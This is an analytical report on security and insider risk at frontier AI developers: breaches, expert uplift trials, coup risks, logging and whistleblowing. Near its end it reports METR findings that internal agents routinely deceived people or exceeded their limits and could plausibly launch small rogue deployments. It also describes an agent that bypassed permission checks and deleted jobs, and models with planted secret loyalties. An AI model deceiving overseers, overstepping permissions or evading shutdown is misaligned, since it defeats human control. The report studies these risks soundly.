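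Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. This is better than Google's record with Linwei Ding, but other activity may have gone unnoticed. Agents that need less than 12 hours to get in can also copy many messages before a same-day response. Anthropic has no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws. It disabled the software until the suppliers had confirmed repairs.

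As far as is known, Cathedral did not need to steal an employee's password. The software already had permission to reach Anthropic's data, so whoever controlled the software could reach the data too.

### Intrusions at OpenAI and access to Mythos Preview

A three-person team from the security firm Hacktron AI found a flaw in the third-party software that runs OpenAI's community forum, according to *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026). The team combined two serious flaws to take over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, then used those accounts to reach the company's software. It got from the first discovery to OpenAI's code repository in less than 72 hours, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. Hacktron reported the flaws to OpenAI, which paid it $6,500 and says it has fixed them.

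The employees had apparently done nothing wrong. An AI assistant becomes more useful as its owner connects it to more of her work, and an intruder who takes over the assistant's account gets the same connections. Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude, so the attack didn't need a secret model. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, said anyone paying $200 a month for such tools could break into a company like OpenAI. He didn't think OpenAI had been careless.

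In an earlier breach, in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024 and reported that the hacker had taken details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual and no customer information had been stolen. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher OpenAI later dismissed over an alleged leak, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

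The public therefore learned of the breach 15 months after the staff did, and only because people talked to a reporter. Hacktron and Cathedral wanted credit for what they found. A foreign intelligence service would want to stay hidden, so the known intrusions at AI companies probably overrepresent security researchers relative to spies.

In April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview for a limited set of partners, a group without permission used the model through access the company had given to a contractor, according to attacksurfaceai. The group had apparently worked out the model's web address from a pattern. A security expert quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) said getting in had taken only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". Tim Mackey of Black Duck, a software security company, thought Anthropic's publicity for the model had amounted to a challenge to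 break in.

The group got past Anthropic's restriction without stealing the model's weights or passing any check on who they were. If a contractor's access can be enough to do this, a developer that vets its own staff perfectly can still fail to control who uses its most dangerous model.

### Workers hired under false names

North Korea has placed IT workers in remote jobs at American companies for years, mainly to earn money for a government under sanctions. In July 2025 a federal court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping them. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, deceived 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. Chapman kept company laptops at her home, so employers saw connections from Arizona while the workers controlled the laptops from abroad.

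Some of these workers can see much more than a payroll system. In another case, announced in June 2025, the department said workers had got jobs at more than 100 US companies with the help of accomplices. One conspirator allegedly opened restricted military data at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

A background check can make this kind of fraud easier to miss. KnowBe4, a company that trains people to recognise security threats, disclosed in 2024 that it had hired a North Korean worker after four video interviews and a background check. The check came back clean because the worker was using a real American's identity. The worker began loading malicious software as soon as the company's laptop arrived, and KnowBe4's security team cut off the laptop's access that evening. Someone who did the job well and copied a few files each month would have been much harder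 to catch.

The department's announcements usually don't name the employers, so we can't tell from them whether any were AI developers. A false identity is harder to keep up in a job that requires regular days in an office. Remote contract jobs are easier targets, and AI companies have many of them. An employer can greatly reduce this risk by checking an identity document in person before handing over a laptop, which costs far less than a deeper background check.

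### How strong an attacker developers can stop

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of attacker. Each level has a matching security standard, so a company that meets the level 3 standard should be able to stop most attackers up to that level.

| Level | Attacker | Typical resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
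| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their highest priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

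In 2026, attacksurfaceai judged that frontier companies were at roughly RAND's level 3. Anthropic's own claim is slightly weaker, because RAND's level 3 includes insiders, while Anthropic's standard excludes sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic has adopted some protections associated with level 4. One allows its machines to run only approved programs. Another limits how fast data can leave its network, although RAND's standard calls for that limit to be built into hardware. Less is publicly known about OpenAI's protections. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels as targets, from level 2 for several dangerous capabilities to level 4 for models that could automate AI research, but these targets don't show which attacks the company can withstand today. No frontier developer is known to claim level 5.

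Hacktron's attack took three people and a subscription to a public model, which are the resources of a level 1 or 2 operation. This doesn't refute the level 3 estimate, because RAND's levels concern model weights and Hacktron gained access to code. But RAND defined its attackers by people, time and money in 2024, before a small team could rent AI agents to do much of the work. An operation that needed ten professionals then may need only two or three now, so a company has to keep improving its security to stay at the same level.

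### Stealing a model and borrowing one

Limits on outgoing data help prevent the theft of model weights because the weights are large. Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and the company lets only 1 gigabyte an hour leave the machines that hold them. A thief would need 2,000 hours, or 83 days, to copy the whole model. Such a limit would not stop someone from using the model through a stolen account, because each answer is only a few kilobytes of text.

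| | Stolen weights | Stolen account |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | The thief can remove them | They stay on, unless the account has an exemption or reaches a helpful-only model |
| Records | The company sees nothing after the theft | The company can log every request |
| How it ends | The company can't get the model back | The company closes the account |

Delaney and colleagues mostly set outside attackers aside because stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a public one, and possibly harder. This is plausible for weights, because a public model has to run on many machines in many data centres to serve its customers, while a company can keep an internal model in fewer places.

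But even if an internal model is no easier to steal than a public one, its theft can do more damage. If each model has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the internal one would do five times as much harm in a thief's hands, the expected harm from its theft is five times as high. The chances may not stay equal, since a capable attacker will put more effort into stealing the more valuable model. Delaney and colleagues themselves expect internal models to become more attractive to thieves if the gap between internal and public models widens.

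One of the paper's co-authors, writing as attacksurfaceai, wants companies to protect riskier internal models more strongly than their best public model, and at least to the standard needed against level 4 attackers. This is consistent with the paper's claim about difficulty, because companies can reasonably give a model stronger protection when more is at stake, even if both models are equally hard to break into.

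The comparison with public models fails for stolen accounts. Few people need to steal an account to use a public model, because they can buy their own. A stolen login to an unreleased or helpful-only model gives an outsider access to a model that no ordinary customer can use.

The harm an outsider can do before the company closes the account depends on the task. Someone planning a biological weapon would probably need the model's help for weeks, so losing the account after two days would be a serious setback. Finding a flaw in widely used software may take a model like Mythos Preview only hours, and the intruder can keep exploiting the flaw after losing access. Against that kind of misuse, making accounts hard to steal helps more than finding the theft a day later. A physical security key, for instance, won't sign in to a fake login page even if the employee is fooled.

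## Whether expert users are safer or more dangerous

Expertise is the one premise of the trusted-insider argument that can also raise the risk. An expert is less likely to misunderstand a model, but an expert who wants to do harm is more likely to succeed, so p may fall while s rises. Which effect is larger depends on what the users are expert in. Most technical staff at an AI company know machine learning and software engineering but may know very little biology.

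### The case for expert users

People who work with dangerous things usually understand the danger, so they are less likely to cause an accident out of curiosity. They can also tell when a model is wrong. In tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released in September 2026, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Some of the model's figures were guesses or were wrong by a factor of ten.

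Experts also have lawful ways to use their skill. A virologist who wants recognition can work on vaccines, and someone who is good at breaking into computers can earn a living testing companies' defences.

Experts can still misjudge their own work with AI. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites an experiment in which experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 20% slower. The experiment used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but people don't automatically judge their own work more accurately when their tools improve.

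More seriously, the ability to catch a model's errors is just as useful to a malicious expert. Anthropic argued that Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare weapons specialists partly because it makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. Those mistakes protect the public from novices, but much less from experts.

### What an insider can do that a customer can't

An expert can judge which of a model's suggestions would work, discard the rest and supply the missing steps. An insider at an AI company may also have knowledge and access that an equally skilled customer lacks. Staff who build or test the safeguards know which requests the filters block and which activity nobody reviews. Some insiders can use a helpful-only version of the model, and some can fine-tune a model until it stops refusing.

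Large computing budgets also help an insider, who can hide a long series of attempts among ordinary experiments. If an agent succeeds at a task only one time in 50, running it 200 times gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts work best where a computer can check the result, such as whether an agent broke into a test system. They help much less in biology, where the user may have to do weeks of laboratory work to find out which of 200 plans is any good.

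### Biology trials with novices

Most published trials measure how much AI helps people with little training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models without safety filters. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks.

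Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group tended to get further before failing. A combined analysis estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or slightly hindered people.

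AI helped novices far more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with up to 13 hours allowed. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so the result doesn't show that novices would match experts who had the same tools.

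The two trials' results are consistent if AI supplies knowledge much more easily than practical skill. An experienced laboratory scientist already has that skill, so the same written guidance may help her more than it would help a novice. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers.

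Developers' tests often leave out experts. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that, in a small trial, neither the company's model nor another AI model, Kimi K3, gave novices material help. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe a large study in which people with little relevant training wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons. They excluded people with medium or high skill because company safety frameworks mainly concern whether a model helps non-experts. That focus is reasonable for public release, but it doesn't cover a biologist on the company's own staff.

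A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argues that help to experts matters more for the worst risks and that it comes first. A trial could obscure this. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1% and an expert's from 10% to 20%. Although the novice's chance rises tenfold and the expert's only doubles, the expert's gain of 10 percentage points is more than 100 times the novice's. Novices may still be the larger danger if the model is public and there are enough of them. Inside a company, a few experts could easily account for most of the risk.

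### The Mythos Preview virology trial

Anthropic tested people with more training before it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It gave PhD-level biologists with no experience in weapons or defence 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
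|---|---|---|
| Biologists with helpful-only Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Helpful-only Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. Even so, nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable.

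The most useful comparison for internal use is with Opus 4.6, which the public could already use. Biologists with the unreleased model averaged 2.3 fewer critical failures than those with Opus 4.6, a reduction of about a third. The difference is meaningful if real, but the groups were small. Biologists with the older Opus 4.5 also had fewer failures than those with Opus 4.6, perhaps because they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Chance and trial conditions could therefore explain much of the gap.

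Mythos Preview did about as well alone as it did with a biologist. Five runs are too few to prove much, but they suggest that an engineer with no biology training could have obtained a document of similar quality. The engineer would have been much less able to find the document's remaining errors, let alone carry out the work it describes.

In a separate exercise, more than a dozen specialists, including virologists and biosecurity researchers, tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos Preview. Anthropic says they could consistently construct largely feasible ones, whereas ten PhD biologists without their background produced no plan that graders thought both owed a lot to the model and was likely to work. The typical specialist rated the model's help at 2 out of 4, meaning it saved meaningful time. So most of the danger from such specialists comes from what they already know, and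 the model makes them faster.

Newer models may be narrowing the gap between specialists and other biologists. Before releasing Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic paired six PhD biologists with experts in using AI and asked each pair to design a defence against a crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist beat all three pairs that had one. In the September version of the exercise, which used Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart.

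These exercises involved only five or six pairs each, and the task was defensive. But if a general biologist with AI can match a specialist, a company has more potentially dangerous experts on its staff than job titles suggest.

Anthropic also tested insiders, though it did not call them that. It asked its own STEM fellows, who have scientific training, to try to use Mythos 5.1 to design a biological agent capable of mass harm. The model contributed substantially to the design work, but graders rated the plans only marginally feasible. The fellows said they needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that got useful answers. In the chemistry tests, Mythos 5 also gave more help to people with more scientific expertise.

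An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that Anthropic's conclusion about that model depends mostly on exercises of this kind. The panels can be very small. Two of the chemists rated the help from Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third rated it zero.

### Cybersecurity trials

The best controlled evidence that separates users by skill level comes from cybersecurity, though newer models have already made it out of date. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers gave half of the 157 participants access to AI and compared novices with technically skilled participants.

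On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. The speed gains and most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant.

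In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) repeated the challenges with AI agents available in April 2026. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The person running them needed no knowledge of cybersecurity, so within months the user's expertise had stopped mattering on these tasks.

Expertise may still matter on harder tasks. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports results from 1,078 teams in a hacking contest, 120 of which used AI agents. AI was associated with large gains for experienced teams and worse results for less skilled ones. The contest, organised by Hack The Box, was not a controlled trial, so the teams that used AI may have differed in other ways. But the result is consistent with research cited by *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted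 Work*, which suggests that AI evens out skill when time is short and favours experts when they have plenty of it. An insider may have months to plan an attack, so AI may favour expert insiders.

### Which experts an AI company employs

Skill in machine learning is more useful for some attacks than for others. Cyberattackers often need to work out how compiled software works, and EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) reports that novices with AI understood such code as well as experts did, although checking the results still required expert knowledge. Many AI company employees write software for a living, so they start much closer to having the skills for a cyberattack than the skills to make a bioweapon.

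For biological weapons, the trusted-insider argument is stronger than a simple count of experts would imply. Suppose 1,000 employees can use an internal model and ten of them have serious laboratory experience with dangerous microbes. The 990 without that experience can probably get better plans from it than from a public model, but they still lack practical skill. But an AI company hires people like the other ten mainly to test whether its models are dangerous, and that work often requires a helpful-only version. The people with the most relevant knowledge may thus also face the fewest safeguards.

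### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

The usual example of a trusted expert turning to mass harm is Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines for about two decades, helped the FBI analyse the spores. The FBI later concluded that he had sent the letters and had acted alone.

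Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 the National Research Council, which reviewed the FBI's science at the bureau's request, found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic evidence was consistent with the anthrax having come from a flask in Ivins's charge, but it supported that link less firmly than the Justice Department had said. The council did not judge whether Ivins was guilty, and the FBI also relied on other evidence, such as his late hours alone in the laboratory. Several of his colleagues never accepted the FBI's conclusion that he was guilty.

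If the FBI was right, Ivins harmed people despite his expertise, respected career and security clearance. His lawful work may even have given him a reason to attack, since investigators thought he wanted to revive support for a struggling vaccine programme. His ordinary duties would also have given him access to anthrax and an innocent explanation for handling it, much as a safety tester at an AI company has an innocent explanation for asking a model about weapons.

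The investigation also showed how hard it can be to pick one expert out of a group. Before focusing on Ivins, the FBI spent years pursuing Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same institute. The government later cleared Hatfill and paid about $5.8 million to settle his lawsuit.

There has been one case, itself disputed, in decades of research on dangerous microbes, which suggests that p is very low among such experts. The case is weaker evidence about what a model would add, because whoever sent the letters did so without one.

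### Leaders who could use a model to gain power

Executives need no technical expertise to be dangerous, because they can direct the people and systems that have it. The fullest account of how company leaders could seize power with an internal model is *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Like Stix and colleagues, Forethought argues that AI systems could replace many of the people whose help a coup needs. Leaders could also build in secret loyalties, so that systems sold to a government or an army would serve the people who made them. They could also keep the strongest AI abilities in areas such as strategy or cyberattack for themselves.

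Stix and colleagues also describe a less direct route. If a company's internal systems speed up its own AI research, its lead may grow unseen by the public until the company has more power than elected governments can check. The disruption of democratic institutions need not involve a coup, and they think it could be gradual or abrupt.

The trusted-insider argument is not very reassuring here. If ten companies each have ten people in a position to attempt something that could end a democracy, and each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year, the chance of an attempt somewhere is about 1% a year. That is high for something so serious. The outcome would depend mostly on whether anyone could succeed, and there are good reasons to doubt that anyone could.

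A model on a company's servers can't hold a capital city by itself. Its owners would also need to control weapons or infrastructure, or have the cooperation of people who do. Forethought responds that armies may hand more work to AI systems, which could have a hidden loyalty. That is possible, but an army would have to buy the systems, fail to find the hidden loyalty, and rely on the systems heavily enough for it to matter.

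Competition also makes it harder to use a secret model against the public. If a rival is only a few months behind, the attempt will soon face models of similar strength. Such misuse becomes more plausible if one company's lead grows quickly, as Stix and colleagues fear, or if several leading companies cooperate.

Staff could also refuse to help, or they could tell a reporter. Planting a secret loyalty in a model today would probably require help from several engineers, and employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have talked freely to journalists about much smaller matters. This obstacle weakens as AI agents take over the engineers' work, and it disappears if the leaders can remove the people who object. Whether a board or regulator could stop the leaders is a question of accountability rather than expertise.

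The remedies for this danger conflict with the premise that users should be few. Forethought recommends sharing powerful capabilities among several parties so that no small group has them alone, but every additional user could also misuse or leak them. Stix and colleagues suggest tiered access and an internal board to oversee how the company uses its systems. That seems the better compromise for models with dangerous abilities in biology, because board members can examine how the leaders use a model without being able to use it themselves.

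## Whether logging and sanctions hold insiders to account

A company has more control over accountability than over its employees' character. It can log what each employee does with a model and punish misuse. The trusted-insider argument depends on employees knowing this and being deterred by it.

### The chain behind deterrence

Deterrence depends on four links. The company records the use of a model, a person or a program reads the records, an investigator works out who was responsible, and that person suffers a penalty. If each link's probability counts only the cases that got past the link before it, then:

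Chance of a penalty = recorded × read × identified × punished

An insider is punished for misuse only if the company records it, reads the record, identifies the culprit and imposes a penalty. If any of these steps always fails, the chance of a penalty is zero. If each works 90% of the time, the chance is 66%. Improving a step that already works well does little. Suppose a company records 90% of misuse, reads 10% of those records, identifies 80% of the culprits in the records it reads and punishes 70% of those it identifies. The chance of a penalty is then 5%. Recording all misuse would raise it only to 5.6%, while reading half the records would raise it to 25%.

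People respond to how likely they think they are to be caught, so staff who believe somebody reads the logs may behave well even if nobody does. The effect disappears once they find out that nobody reads them.

Each step in holding insiders to account can fail in practice. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, warns in *Zero risk isn't the job* that refusing AI agents to staff who want them produces "shadow adoption", which leaves no records.

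Records can also go unread for months, as Google's records of Linwei Ding's uploads did. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office made a similar complaint about the tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. One incident in April 2026 went undetected for about three months. People may also dismiss the warnings they do see. Anthropic found that staff had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks, which then stayed in use longer than they should have. The Anthropic cases involve models rather than dishonest employees, but catching an employee also requires someone to read the records and take warnings seriously.

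When several people could have used the same login or access key, a log of its requests doesn't necessarily show who made them. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained an access key that let them use models including Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company document of that name. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out.

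We know least about penalties. Delaney and colleagues want companies to tell regulators about staff who break security rules, whether or not they meant harm, and about how many people the companies have flagged as possible risks. If companies also reported what happened to those people, a regulator could estimate how often misconduct has consequences.

### What companies disclose about monitoring staff

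The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026) twice a year. The index includes a survey on internal AI use. Five of the eight companies rated in winter 2025 took part (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Five of nine took part in summer 2026, and *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) names the four that did not respond.

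| | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |
| Did not answer | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI |
| Answers on safeguards for wide internal use | 4 | 2 |
| Said they log all internal use and keep it for at least 30 days | 1 | 1 |
| Said they analyse all internal use for abnormal activity | 0 | 1 |
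| Said they give helpful-only models only to staff with a research need, for a limited time | 2 | 0 |

Companies could skip questions, so a low number may reflect skipped questions rather than missing safeguards. In one of the four winter answers, the company said only that it had a "nuanced rigorous approach" that varied by product and type of harm.

Companies' answers about logging are also unstable. In the July 2025 edition, Future of Life Institute recorded that both xAI and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, logged all internal use. In its November survey, only one company chose that option, so at least one of the two had changed its answer or skipped the question. In July, xAI also said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal use, which means it reported keeping records but had no stated duty to use them.

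OpenAI gave a much fuller answer in 2026 than in 2025, when it only referred to its rules for models with Critical capabilities. It now has a frontier model review all standard internal use of coding agents, including the agents' reasoning. The reviewing model alerts staff to actions that may go against the user's intent or break the company's security and compliance rules. Only the second kind of alert is much use against a dishonest employee, because the agent may be doing exactly what the employee wants. OpenAI told Future of Life Institute that internal use becomes a concern as models get better at cyberattacks "not because of misuse", but because a model might copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research.

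Anthropic's disclosures have a similar emphasis. An appendix to its February 2026 report listed automated review of staff's use of Claude Code, checks on proposed code changes and security monitoring. By August, researchers who specialise in controlling untrustworthy models were reading about 50 flagged cases a week, according to thezvi. That is about 2,600 a year, or roughly one for every two employees. This could be plenty if the automated screening picks the right cases, but the reviewers are mainly looking for misbehaving models.

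The largest developers monitor internal use much more than they did a year ago, but mostly for a purpose other than detecting misuse by people, which is what the trusted-insider argument requires. The same logs could also serve that purpose if companies had someone check them for such misuse.

### When an agent did it

An agent's actions may appear in the logs under the name of an employee who never asked for them. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and old instructions allowed them to act without asking permission. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which staff discovered because the jobs were missing.

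Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but can't confirm this because it wasn't logging that employee's use of AI. Nothing suggests that the employee wanted the deletion, but a log could have shown that they didn't, so logging protects honest staff as well as exposing dishonest ones. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks.

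Even a complete log would leave some doubt about intent. If an engineer asks an agent to free up space and it deletes a rival team's results, the log records the request and the deletion but not whether the engineer intended the deletion. If agents do something harmful 100 times a year and the employee intended it twice, an investigator who always believes "the agent misunderstood me" will be right 98 times but miss both offenders, while one who punishes everybody will punish 98 honest people.

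Companies can reduce doubt about who is responsible for an agent's actions by giving every agent its own identity, tying it to a named person, and keeping a record of the instructions that agents pass to one another. They could also hold employees responsible for whatever their agents do. That would encourage closer supervision, but harsh penalties would also encourage people to hide accidents. A better rule might punish people lightly for mistakes they report promptly and severely for concealing them.

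### Insiders who keep the records and executives who overrule them

Some insiders run the monitoring, so they may know which records exist and be able to change them. Bruce Ivins helped the FBI analyse spores from the 2001 anthrax letters before it concluded that he had sent the letters. Limiting how many people can alter the logs helps, though less against spies, who may seek out jobs with that access. A company can also give a second team or an outside firm a copy of the logs that the monitoring team cannot change.

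Executives are harder to hold to account because the reviewers work for them. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews serious risks inside the company. It also says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Both points concern decisions about models rather than disciplining staff, but reviewers who can't stop an executive from deploying a model would probably struggle to investigate that executive's own use of it.

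A power to overrule reviewers isn't improper in itself, because reviewers can be wrong and someone has to settle disagreements. It would be safer if executives had to give the board written reasons each time they used it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect directors, is another possible check. The trust could have asked for an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so, according to thezvi.

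### Penalties that come too late

Punishment cannot undo a mass killing or recall every copy of a stolen model. It prevents such harm only if the offender fears it beforehand, and some offenders don't. Someone who expects to die in an attack does not fear losing a career, and someone with a foreign government's protection may expect to flee abroad, as Ali Alzabarah of Twitter did. If a thief thinks there is a 50% chance that investigators will identify him, but an 80% chance that he will be out of reach by then, he expects only a 10% chance of punishment.

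Penalties also can't keep increasing with the harm, which limits how well they deter the worst acts. A court can do little more to someone who kills a million people than to someone who kills ten. The threat of dismissal or prison works best on people who want to keep their present lives, such as an engineer tempted to take documents to a new job.

Logs can help stop irreversible harm only if someone reads them in time to intervene. A weekly review could interrupt a weapons plan that takes two months, but not a theft that takes an afternoon. Fast, irreversible acts need controls that block them beforehand. Anthropic, for example, requires two people to approve access to its model weights, and by August it had also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to the systems that hold the weights.

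### Why staff are still easier to hold to account than customers

Despite these gaps, a company knows far more about its employees than about its customers. A customer who loses an account can open another under a different name, but a dismissed employee can't easily get the same job back. If a company could identify 90% of the employees who misuse a model but only 10% of the customers who do, and the other steps leading to a penalty were equally likely to succeed for both groups, the employees would be nine times as likely to be penalized. The real difference may be larger, because many of the people who misuse public models live where the local police would not act against them.

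Staff records can also be more complete than customer records. Anthropic has agreed to retain no data from some customers. It plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, because it has caught some attacks only by comparing many requests over time. A company can decide to keep all records of its own staff's use. Such records also make good evidence, as prosecutors are showing with Abdulrahman Alfozan's searches.

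Accountability is a sound reason to expect less deliberate misuse per person from staff than from anonymous customers. The size of the difference depends on how many of the logs someone reads, and companies rarely publish that figure.

### Whistleblowers and incident reports

When a company's leaders are the problem, an employee who reports them may be the only working check. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their whistleblowing policies in the 2026 survey, while Google DeepMind and Z.ai said that nothing had changed since the previous year. The Future of Life Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai.

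At OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the people who handle reports can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without management's approval. All three companies' policies protect contractors and suppliers' staff with access to company systems. This protection could matter a good deal at Anthropic, where vendor workers have outnumbered employees. Only two of the policies protect former employees, and only two explicitly cover misleading statements to regulators or the public.

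The companies promise less about what happens after an employee makes a report. Only one of the three gave a timetable. It said it would acknowledge a report within 7 days and send an update within 30, but it set no deadline for a result. Meta is developing a procedure that would send reports of catastrophic danger to an internal governance body, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. An employee worried about the chief AI officer would have reason to hesitate before using it.

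Two companies said they fully protect staff who go to outsiders when internal channels fail. One of them added that its policy specifically protects reports to government agencies that enforce the law, although the question also mentioned journalists and civil-society groups. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's policy as reasonable but said the company undermined it in practice by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of the company.

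Logging can make whistleblowing riskier. An employee who gathers documents for a regulator may look just like a thief in the logs, and the company she is reporting controls those logs. A company that monitors its staff closely therefore needs a reporting channel that its security team can't trace.

Incident reporting rules make the company responsible for disclosure, so it doesn't depend on an employee brave enough to come forward. Delaney and colleagues note that California usually gives companies 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU Code of Practice allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on severity. But neither companies nor whistleblowers can report an incident that nobody has noticed, and as agents take over more of the work, fewer employees will be in a position to see what happened.

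Outside reviewers can look for what the company has missed. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. None of them could veto the report, but each could redact its own non-public information or leave the project without the public hearing about it. METR says it did not design the pilot "to provide robust accountability", and that it made some decisions partly because it needed good relations with the companies. A regulator with the power to inspect the logs wouldn't need the companies' goodwill, but regulators in California and New York can't check what companies report about internal use.

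## What internal AI agents have done without being asked

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and could read the models' unedited reasoning. It concluded in its Frontier Risk Report that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, which is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This finding doesn't depend on any employee intending harm.

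METR also concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the agents couldn't have made a rogue deployment highly robust. It judged that they couldn't have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

### Why METR thought small rogue deployments were plausible

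The agents could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which an agent would need to stay hidden for long.

Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The usual misconduct was therefore closer to cheating on an exam than to plotting a takeover, though a capable enough agent can still do a lot of damage this way.

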